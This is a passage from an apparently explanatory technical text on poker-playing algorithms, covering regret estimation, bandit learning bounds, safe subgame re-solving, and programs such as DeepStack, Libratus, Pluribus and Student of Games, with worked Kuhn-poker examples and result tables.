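In the queen example, if player 2's strategy stays fixed, the average result of a call approaches $(2b-2k)/(b+k)$. If player 1 always checks the queen, the decision to call or fold comes up in a fraction $(b+k)/6$ of hands. Multiplying the average result by this fraction gives $(2b-2k)/6$, which is the exact counterfactual value of calling. The paper gives general conditions under which its estimates equal the true values. Under those conditions, CFR and the online algorithms perform the same calculation.

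Old results become misleading when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose player 1's first 50 calls all lost 2, and player 2 then starts betting every card, so that calls break even on average. A plain average of the results typically takes another 50 calls to rise to −1, the value of folding. An estimator that gives each new result 10% of the weight takes about seven, but it is noisier while the opponent's strategy stays the same.

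In tests on one-card poker, both algorithms did best against some of the weak opponents. They also had the highest win rate in matches with few hands, ahead of several leading methods. This is encouraging for short matches, but one-card poker has only a few betting decisions.

### Reusing a hand for other cards

An opponent model lets a player apply what they learned while holding the queen to decisions they make while holding the king. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to do some of this without a model. The opponent can't see the player's private cards, so they would have acted the same way if the player had held different cards and made the same bets. One round of play therefore provides evidence about all the cards the player could have held.

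To value a new strategy $\sigma$ while playing $\sigma'$, the method gives each imagined hand $z'$ the weight

$$\frac{\pi_i^{\sigma}(z')}{\sum_{z''}\pi_i^{\sigma'}(z'')}$$

where the sum covers all the hands that would have looked the same to the opponent. The opponent's probabilities cancel again.

For example, suppose player 1 checks every queen and calls a third of the bets that follow. They check half of their kings and always call with them. Player 1 wants to know how much they would earn by checking every king. When they call a bet and see a jack, they can count the hand as if they had held the king, with a weight of 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/2), or 1.2, whichever card they really held. Ordinary reweighting would use only the hands with the king and give each a weight of 2. Reusing the queen hands as well gives two thirds more observations of called bluffs, each with a smaller weight.

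The method can also evaluate a fold the player could have made earlier in the hand, since the amount lost by folding is known. It can't evaluate a call the player could have made instead of folding unless someone reveals the opponent's cards.

These estimates are unbiased if the player sees all the cards after each hand and their strategy gives every possible line of play a nonzero probability. Hidden cards can introduce a bias, because the player may imagine holding a card that the opponent has. The bias matters a lot with a three-card deck, but much less with 52 cards.

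Bowling and colleagues tested this on a million hands of limit hold'em between two programs, S2298 and PsOpti4. They used S2298's hands to estimate how well it and two other programs, CFR8 and Orange, would do against PsOpti4. The table gives the typical error of these estimates, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, after 1,000 hands when folded cards stay hidden.

| Method | S2298, which played | CFR8 | Orange |
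|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted results only | 161 | 1,309 | 765 |
| Adding other private cards | 133 | 250 | 256 |
| Adding other cards and a correction for luck | 127 | 162 | 237 |

The correction for luck compares each hand with what the players could expect to win if they simply bet and called in the remaining rounds. The best combination of methods reduced the errors to between 56 and 80 when all cards were revealed.

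This is a big improvement for strategies the player didn't use. A player choosing among prepared strategies with UCB1 would normally learn only about the one in use, but with reuse each hand helps rate all of them. Still, strong players aim to win about 50 on this scale, so even with the smallest error in the table, 1,000 hands are too few to separate two good strategies.

### The best known rates

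Theorists call learning from one's own results in a game tree the extensive-form bandit problem. If the player knows the game tree, regret can grow much more slowly than $T^{3/4}$. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem*, cite a method whose expected regret is of order

$$\sqrt{HAT}$$

where $H$ is the largest number of decisions the player can face in one hand, and $A$ is the total number of actions over all the player's information sets. It assumes that the opponent's choices don't depend on earlier hands.

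The dependence on $T$ can't be improved in general. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that any method that receives only payoffs as feedback must have external regret of at least order $\sqrt T$ against an arbitrary opponent, even in simple games.

If both players learn from their own results, their average strategies can approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, but their current strategies can't do better than $t^{-1/4}$ unless the players communicate. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that achieves the $t^{-1/4}$ rate up to logarithmic factors, and extends the method to game trees. The method uses a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero, which limits the effect of noisy estimates.

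### Opponents who change or adapt

External regret compares the player with one fixed strategy, which is a weak standard if the opponent changes style during the match. The 2026 algorithm for tracking the best strategy bounds regret against any sequence of $K$ strategies, each used for one stretch of the match. With its parameter tuned to $K$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{K\cdot HAT}$, ignoring logarithms. If an opponent goes through three styles, the bound is about 1.7 times as large as for one style, but the player is compared with the best response to each style.

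After each hand, the algorithm replaces a small share of the strategy at every decision it visited with uniform play. For three styles in 1,000 hands, this share is 0.3%. It keeps an action that has done badly for a long time likely enough that the player can return to it quickly. The update is fast because it changes the strategy only at decisions in the hand just played. However, Pasteris and colleagues assume that the opponent's choices are fixed before the match. An opponent who reacts to the player also raises the problem of policy regret.

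Ito and colleagues allow opponents who react, but measure the player's results against a weaker standard, the best payoff that a deterministic plan could guarantee. In games where equilibrium requires mixing, the player's total shortfall against this standard never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the match lasts.

The proof is short. The algorithm's external regret is at most $8\sqrt{mT}+2$ for $m$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. The equilibrium payoff exceeds the deterministic guarantee by some amount $\Delta$, so the shortfall is at most

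$$8\sqrt{mT}+2-\Delta T$$

The last term eventually outgrows the first, so this expression has a maximum, which is $16m/\Delta+2$.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 has eight deterministic plans that avoid obvious mistakes. The best of them guarantees −1/6 per hand, while an equilibrium strategy guarantees −1/18. A player could therefore meet this standard and still lose three times as much as with equilibrium play. The fixed maximum is about 4,600 chips.

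### How many hands does it take?

Against the player 2 who never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium strategy, player 1's best plan earns 1/9 of a chip per hand more than equilibrium play. A learner with an average regret below 1/9 would therefore do better than equilibrium play.

If we treat the eight plans as eight actions, the bound from Ito and colleagues guarantees an average regret of about $45/\sqrt T$ chips. Here is how many hands it and two other bounds require for an average regret of 1/9:

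| Bound | Hands |
|---|---|
| Choosing among eight plans | 166,000 |
| $\sqrt{HAT}$ with $H=2$ and $A=12$, ignoring constants | 31,000 |
| Outcome sampling with uniform exploration, 2009 bound, 90% confidence | 1.2 billion |

The last figure would be even higher if it accounted for exploration. All three bounds assume the worst possible opponent, so a learner will usually need far fewer hands.

We can get a more realistic figure from a single decision. Suppose player 2 always bets the king and bluffs with a fifth of their jacks. Calling with the queen then loses 1/3 of a chip more than folding on average, but the difference varies from hand to hand with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Player 1 needs 80 calls for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. Player 1 holds a queen and faces a bet in a fifth of hands, so making 80 calls takes 400 hands if they call every time.

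Those calls lose about 18 chips compared with equilibrium play, which calls a third of the time. Folding afterwards saves 1/9 of a chip per bet, so player 1 needs another 800 hands to recover the loss. Player 1 can instead keep calling a third of the time while learning, which loses nothing relative to equilibrium play but takes 1,200 hands to collect 80 calls. Either way, player 1 is no better off than with equilibrium play until about hand 1,200.

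Player 1 can learn faster by assuming that player 2 always bets the king, because player 1 can then estimate how often player 2 bluffs from the betting frequency alone. About 650 hands then give the same confidence without player 1 ever calling. But this assumption is a simple opponent model, and it would mislead player 1 if player 2 sometimes checked the king.

Hoehn and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments on Kuhn poker. One learner estimated player 2's two action probabilities, while the other used Exp3, which works from payoffs alone, to choose among seven strategies. These included every strategy that could be a best response, which gave Exp3 a considerable initial advantage. It also kept separate scores for each card and credited every strategy that would have made the same choices.

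Against a typical opponent, the model-based learner came close to the maximum profit after 200 hands, while Exp3 had not done so after 900. Exp3 did worst against all but one of the six opponents. The model-based learner could also start exploiting its opponent early. Switching from exploration to exploitation after 50 hands worked well in matches of 50 to 400 hands. The opponents never changed strategy, which favoured the model. Exp3's guarantee also covers opponents who change all the time, but this is of little use if the match ends before the player has learned anything.

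Hoehn and colleagues say that matches against people last a few hundred hands at most. That is too few hands to learn a hold'em strategy from payoffs alone, or even to make small improvements to one. It can be enough to choose among a few prepared strategies if the opponent makes large mistakes. For example, the best response to A60 won over two small bets per hand more against it than equilibrium play did, a difference that would show up well within 1,000 hands. Learning without a model is more useful for programs that play each other for hundreds of thousands of hands, especially if they don't know the game tree.

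## Computing a strategy during play by re-solving

When it is their turn, strong poker programs usually run CFR on the rest of the hand, playing both sides themselves. The opponent in this calculation is imaginary and plays as well as possible. The programs usually don't model their real opponent or learn from the results of the match.

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, and programs that compute a complete strategy in advance have to reduce these to about 10^14. Re-solving during play mainly helps because much less of the game remains later in a hand, so a program can solve a far more precise version of it. This is difficult because, in a game with hidden information, the rest of the game isn't a separate problem.

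### Why solving the rest of the game alone fails

A subgame is everything that can follow a given sequence of public events, such as bets and face-up cards. It includes every combination of hidden cards the players could hold, so the program needs a probability for each combination. The obvious way to get these probabilities is to assume that both players have followed a strategy computed in advance, called the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the term unsafe subgame solving for solving a subgame under this assumption.

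In the queen example, suppose player 1's blueprint is the equilibrium strategy that checks every card and calls a bet with a queen a third of the time. Player 2's blueprint always bets with a king and bets with a jack a third of the time. When player 2 bets, player 1 recomputes only whether to call or fold. With a queen, both choices lose 1 chip on average against these bets, so always folding the queen is a correct solution to the subgame. But if player 2 then bets every jack, player 1 loses 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the equilibrium loss. The calculation treated player 2's betting frequencies as fixed, but player 2 can change them.

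Brown and Sandholm's example, Coin Toss, shows that the method can also make a poor blueprint worse. Player 1 sees how a coin lands and either sells it or plays. Selling is worth 0.50 to player 1 for heads and −0.50 for tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 for a right guess and wins 1 for a wrong one. Player 2 can also forfeit, which is never sensible because it gives player 1 as much as a wrong guess.

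In the blueprint, player 1 plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. Player 1 can exploit this strategy to win 0.50 per game. If player 2 re-solves the guess using the blueprint's probabilities, heads is 60% likely after player 1 plays, so player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can then win 0.75 per game by always selling on heads and always playing on tails. If player 2 had instead guessed heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise, player 1 could have won no more than zero on average.

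### Giving the opponent an alternative

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found a way to recompute a subgame without making the overall strategy more exploitable. For each hand the opponent could hold, the program stores the most the opponent could earn by entering the subgame against the earlier strategy. It then solves a modified game:

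1. Chance deals the hidden cards. The program's own hands have the probabilities that its earlier play implies, while the opponent's hands have the probabilities they would have if the opponent always tried to reach the subgame.
2. The opponent looks at their hand and either takes its stored value, which ends the game, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the normal rules.

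CFR solves this game for both players, and the program keeps only its own strategy.

Re-solving is provably safe because each player has a fallback. The opponent can always take the stored value, so no hand earns less than that. The program can always return to its earlier strategy, which allows no hand to earn more. In equilibrium each hand is therefore worth exactly its stored value. Entering the subgame can't be worth more than that, so the opponent can't profit by changing how they play earlier.

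In the queen example, player 1 calls with a king, folds a jack, and calls with the queen with probability $c$. Player 2's expected payoffs from betting are

$$\text{jack: } -\tfrac12-\tfrac32c,\qquad \text{king: } 1+\tfrac12c$$

The stored values are those under the equilibrium strategy, −1 for the jack and 7/6 for the king. Player 1 must call at least a third of the time to keep the jack at or below −1, and at most a third of the time to keep the king at or below 7/6. Player 1 can therefore use the two stored values to find the right calling frequency, exactly one third, without estimating how often player 2 bets either card.

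The stored values replace an opponent model. Re-solving uses them to limit what the opponent can earn with each hand, so the guarantee holds whichever hands the opponent chooses to bet.

Re-solving guarantees only that exploitability will be no higher than that of the strategy that supplied the values. This guarantee is slightly weaker when the values are approximate. If the earlier strategy's counterfactual regret is at most $\epsilon_S$ at each of the opponent's $n$ information sets at the start of the subgame, and the new solution is exploitable by $\epsilon_R$ in the modified game, exploitability rises by at most $(n-1)\epsilon_S+\epsilon_R$.

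Burch and colleagues tested this on Leduc poker. They started from an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the second-round strategies and recomputed them. With re-solving, exploitability fell towards zero as the number of CFR iterations grew, but with an unsafe method it stayed near 0.080 chips per hand.

Another test started with a strategy that couldn't tell some cards apart and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving with full card information reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. Unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than re-solving against the original strategy. It can be the better choice for a player with a reliable opponent model, in this case information about how the opponent played the earlier rounds.

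Re-solving can also save memory. The same paper's CFR-D algorithm stores strategies only for the early part of a game and re-solves the subgames when needed. It could in principle solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, while the full strategy would take over 200 terabytes. It takes much more computing time, however, because every iteration has to solve the subgames again.

### Improving on the blueprint

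Basic re-solving is not guaranteed to improve the strategy. In Coin Toss, the blueprint is already a solution of the modified game, so player 2 might keep forfeiting a quarter of the time. Maxmargin, an earlier method, instead maximises the smallest reduction in the opponent's values. Player 2 then guesses heads 5/8 of the time, and player 1 can win 0.375.

Brown and Sandholm's addition, reach subgame solving, also uses the value the opponent gave up on the way to the subgame. Under the blueprint, when the coin lands heads, playing is worth 0 to player 1 and selling is worth 0.50. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing rise to 0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to switch from selling. This lets player 2 guess tails more often and reach the optimal strategy. If several subgames rely on the same margin for increase, they have to share it, or the opponent could profit from all of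 them together.

The program can also replace the blueprint's values with estimates of the values when both sides play well. This loses the strict guarantee, but a rough blueprint can estimate values well even when its strategy is poor. For a shortened version of no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm used a simplified game 0.02% the size of the full one. The resulting strategies were beatable for 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one seat and 21 in the other. But the second player's equilibrium winnings in the simplified game were 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37.

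The table shows exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, in a larger version of that game. The blueprints used 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets to group 1,286,792 card situations.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
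| Estimated values, with reach and an allowance for errors | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with the two coarse blueprints but made the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Good results elsewhere are therefore a poor reason to rely on it, especially in games too large for anyone to measure exploitability.

The same methods help when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include. Older programs treated a bet of \$101 as though it were \$100. Nested subgame solving instead adds the actual bet to the game and computes a response to it. It can do this again after the next unexpected bet.

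### Continual re-solving

DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, re-solves at every decision and never stores a complete strategy. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) call this continual re-solving in *DeepStack*. The program keeps two lists throughout each hand. One is its range, the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards given how it has played. The other contains a value for each pair of cards the opponent could hold.

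1. At the start, every pair of cards in the range is equally likely, and each opponent hand has the value of being dealt it.
2. On its turn, the program builds the modified game from the two lists, runs CFR and draws an action from the result.
3. It updates its range by multiplying the probability of each hand by the probability of the chosen action with that hand, then rescaling. It replaces the opponent's values with those the solver calculated for that action.
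4. When new public cards appear, it removes impossible hands from its range and looks up the opponent's values for those cards in the last solution.
5. After the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

Suppose player 1's strategy in Kuhn poker checks every jack, 80% of queens and half of kings. After a check, player 1's range is 43% jack, 35% queen and 22% king. A program playing as player 1 has its own card as input, but it still has to compute a strategy for all three cards because the opponent can't see which one it holds.

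The last rule is surprising, since a bet usually reveals something about the opponent's cards. In the equilibrium where player 1 checks every card, player 2's best options after the check are worth −1 with a jack, 0 with a queen and 7/6 with a king. Betting the queen would be worth only −1/2. If player 2 bets, the program still keeps 0 as the queen's value. This gives player 2 no incentive to bet the queen, because checking it is already worth 0. DeepStack also doesn't need to translate unusual bet sizes, because the stored values don't depend on the opponent's actual action.

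Some programs use a guess about the opponent's range to speed up the calculation. In *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* by Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), the modified game deals the opponent a hand more often if the previous solution made that hand likely. The method remains sound as long as every possible hand keeps a positive weight.

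### Values at a depth limit

Early in a hand, even the rest of the game is too large to solve in a few seconds. A poker program can't stop searching after a few moves and estimate the value of each position with a single number, as a chess program would, because the value of a player's cards depends on how both players reached the position.

To see why, suppose player 2 searches in Kuhn poker after a check from player 1, who checks with every card, and the search stops right after a bet. In equilibrium, betting the jack is worth −1, the same as checking it. If the search used −1 as a fixed value for that bet, betting every jack would look no worse than betting a third of them, as in equilibrium. But player 1 would respond to the extra bluffs by calling with every queen, and each bluff would then lose 2. If player 2 almost never bluffed, player 1 would fold every queen, and a bluff would lose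 only 1/2 on average.

A value function for CFR therefore takes the public cards, the pot size and both players' ranges, and returns a counterfactual value for each hand of each player. The ranges change with every CFR iteration, so the program must re-evaluate the function each time. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that the function can treat each public situation separately but in general can't split the problem any further. In the paper's tests on three games, depth-limited CFR produced strategies with low exploitability only when the value network was close to optimal.

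DeepStack's value function consists of neural networks with seven hidden layers of 500 units. Its designers trained one by solving 10 million random situations after the fourth public card. They used that network to help solve 1 million situations after the third card, which supplied the training data for another network. If the values are within $\epsilon$ of correct and each search runs $T$ iterations, exploitability is less than

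$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. That cut each search to about 10 million decision points and less than five seconds on one graphics card, but the theorem no longer applies.

In *Don't Predict Counterfactual Values, Predict Expected Values Instead*, Wołosiuk, Świechowski and Mańdziuk point out that such a network doesn't have to learn the probability that weights each counterfactual value, because the program can calculate it exactly from the opponent's range.

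Suppose player 2's range after a bet is one quarter jack and three quarters king. If player 1 holds the king, player 2 must have the jack, so calling has an expected payoff of 2. Its counterfactual value is 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. The network can predict the expected payoff, and the program can then multiply it by 1/4. This makes learning easier because similar hands have similar expected payoffs, even when they block different opponent hands.

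Wołosiuk and colleagues reduced the error in the predicted counterfactual values by 9% to 16% when the network grouped hands into buckets, and by 3% to 8% without buckets. With buckets, a two-layer network was generally no worse than a seven-layer network of the older design. They measured prediction errors, not how much better a complete poker program would play.

### Other ways to search during play

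*Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) adapts outcome sampling to build the game tree as it goes and concentrate on plays that fit the current match. The resulting method, online outcome sampling, doesn't need stored opponent values or a trained network. Every simulated play begins at the start of the game, and some follow branches that the real match has ruled out. These samples let the solver correct the earlier choices that determine which hidden cards are likely now.

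When the program changes focus during a match, the importance weights can give early samples too much influence. If 1,000 of the first million samples reach the current decision, each has a weight of about 1,000. If 500,000 of the next million reach it after the program starts concentrating on this decision, each has a weight of about 2. The two groups would count equally, even though the early samples come from much worse strategies. The algorithm rescales the weights to prevent this.

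Online outcome sampling approaches an equilibrium as search time grows, but that can take too long to be useful. Lisý and colleagues compared it with information-set Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible hidden states and has no equilibrium guarantee. With a tenth of a second per move, the two tied in a small version of Goofspiel when online outcome sampling moved first. In a 13-card version with one second per move, online outcome sampling won only 28% of those games against the standard form of tree search.

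Šustr and colleagues instead used outcome sampling inside continual re-solving. Each search starts from the current situation, so the program can discard the parts of the game that play has already passed. Errors add up because each search relies on opponent values from the previous one. The method's exploitability fell faster than that of online outcome sampling in games where those values settled quickly, such as a small version of liar's dice, but it did worse in Goofspiel. In phantom tic-tac-toe, little is public beyond the number of moves made, so re-solving barely shrinks the problem.

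Growing-tree CFR combines re-solving with a search tree that expands during the calculation. Schmid, Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *Player of Games* (2021), which describes a program later renamed Student of Games. The search alternates between updating strategies on the current tree and adding new public situations to it through simulated plays. CFR performs the updates, using values from a network at the tree's leaves. Action suggestions from the network also help the tree grow towards the most relevant future situations rather than equally in every direction.

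| | Online outcome sampling | Continual re-solving | Growing-tree CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search starts from | the beginning of the game | the current public situation | the current public situation |
| Kept between decisions | regrets and average strategies in the stored tree | own range and opponent values | own range and opponent values |
| Beyond the search tree | random play to the end | a value network in DeepStack, random play in the sampled version | a network for values and actions |
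| Main difficulty | noisy estimates and growing memory use | errors in the stored values | training an accurate network |

Student of Games played chess and Go strongly. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em. It also beat the best previous program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden opponent. For a new game without a trained network, online outcome sampling or sampled re-solving is easier to start with. The choice between them depends mainly on how much the public information narrows down the game.

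### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

In 2015 Claudico, a program that relied on abstraction, lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Within two years, programs that searched during play had beaten professionals.

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The organisers asked each player to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes to the top three. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, about ten times what professionals consider a sizable margin. Against the only 11 players who finished, it won an estimated 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

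The researchers also tested DeepStack with local best response, a method that knows a program's action probabilities and looks for profitable replies, assuming nobody will bet again. The method won more than 3,000 milli-big-blinds per hand from each of four older programs but lost over 350 per hand to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack had fewer large weaknesses than they did, but a deeper search might have found some.

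Libratus faced stronger opponents in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it defeated four top specialists over 120,000 hands, winning 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and finishing ahead of each player individually. Libratus used a blueprint early in the hand and nested subgame solving later. Because the two programs played different opponents, DeepStack's higher win rate doesn't mean it was the better program.

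Pluribus extended search to six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. In the other, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand in the second experiment.

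Pluribus followed its blueprint in the first betting round and searched in later ones. With six players, it couldn't search to the end of the hand. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* explains that Pluribus looked several moves ahead and considered different strategies that the players might adopt from there.

### Search in 2025 and 2026

Poker has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a program can list a player's whole range. Fog-of-war chess (also called dark chess) has far too many possible positions to list. Obscuro, which Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2025, instead searches from a sample of positions that fit what it has observed, and it beat the world's best human players.

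Stratego has even more hidden information, because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. DeepNash reached expert level at the game without searching during play. In late 2025, a program called Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, combined self-play learning with search and played much better than top human players.

Poker search now runs on much smaller machines than the supercomputer Libratus used during its matches. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reports results from a single desktop-class device. Its solver divides each CFR iteration among five processor threads while evaluating the value network on a graphics processor. An iteration after the first betting round takes 47 to 54 milliseconds on a tree with over a billion histories, so the program can complete about 100 iterations in five seconds. On a subgame from the last betting round, its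 strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as the one PokerRL, an open-source solver, produced in the same time.

Gravel, a newer method due for presentation at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026, keeps search safe through regularisation instead of offering the opponent an alternative payoff. Regularisation generally means penalising strategies that move too far from a reference. Gravel can start a search at any point in the game and produces an explicit strategy.

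In two-player no-limit hold'em, Gravel did significantly better against Slumbot than both Student of Games and ReBeL, an earlier program that combined search with self-play learning. It used a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. This is strong evidence that safe search doesn't need the modified game of 2013, though results against one opponent don't measure exploitability.

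### Weak opponents and games with more players

Re-solving isn't designed to exploit a weak opponent. In the queen example, player 1 keeps calling with a third of queens even after 1,000 hands in which player 2 never bluffs. Folding every queen would earn more, but it would let player 2 earn more with a jack than the jack's stored value. Similarly, DeepStack computes its action probabilities during play, but they don't depend on what the opponent did in earlier hands.

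Lisý and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. In a small version of Goofspiel, online outcome sampling only broke even with tree search, although tree search was making exploitable mistakes. They suggest computing a restricted Nash response instead.

The safety guarantee also requires a two-player game in which the payoffs add up to zero, so that a limit on what the opponent can earn is also a limit on what the program can lose. With three players, what each opponent can earn also depends on the other opponent's strategy. If both opponents change their play, the stored values no longer limit the program's losses. Pluribus beat professionals without such a guarantee, so its results show that search can work well in multiplayer poker, but not that its strategy was close to an equilibrium or safe against every group of opponents.
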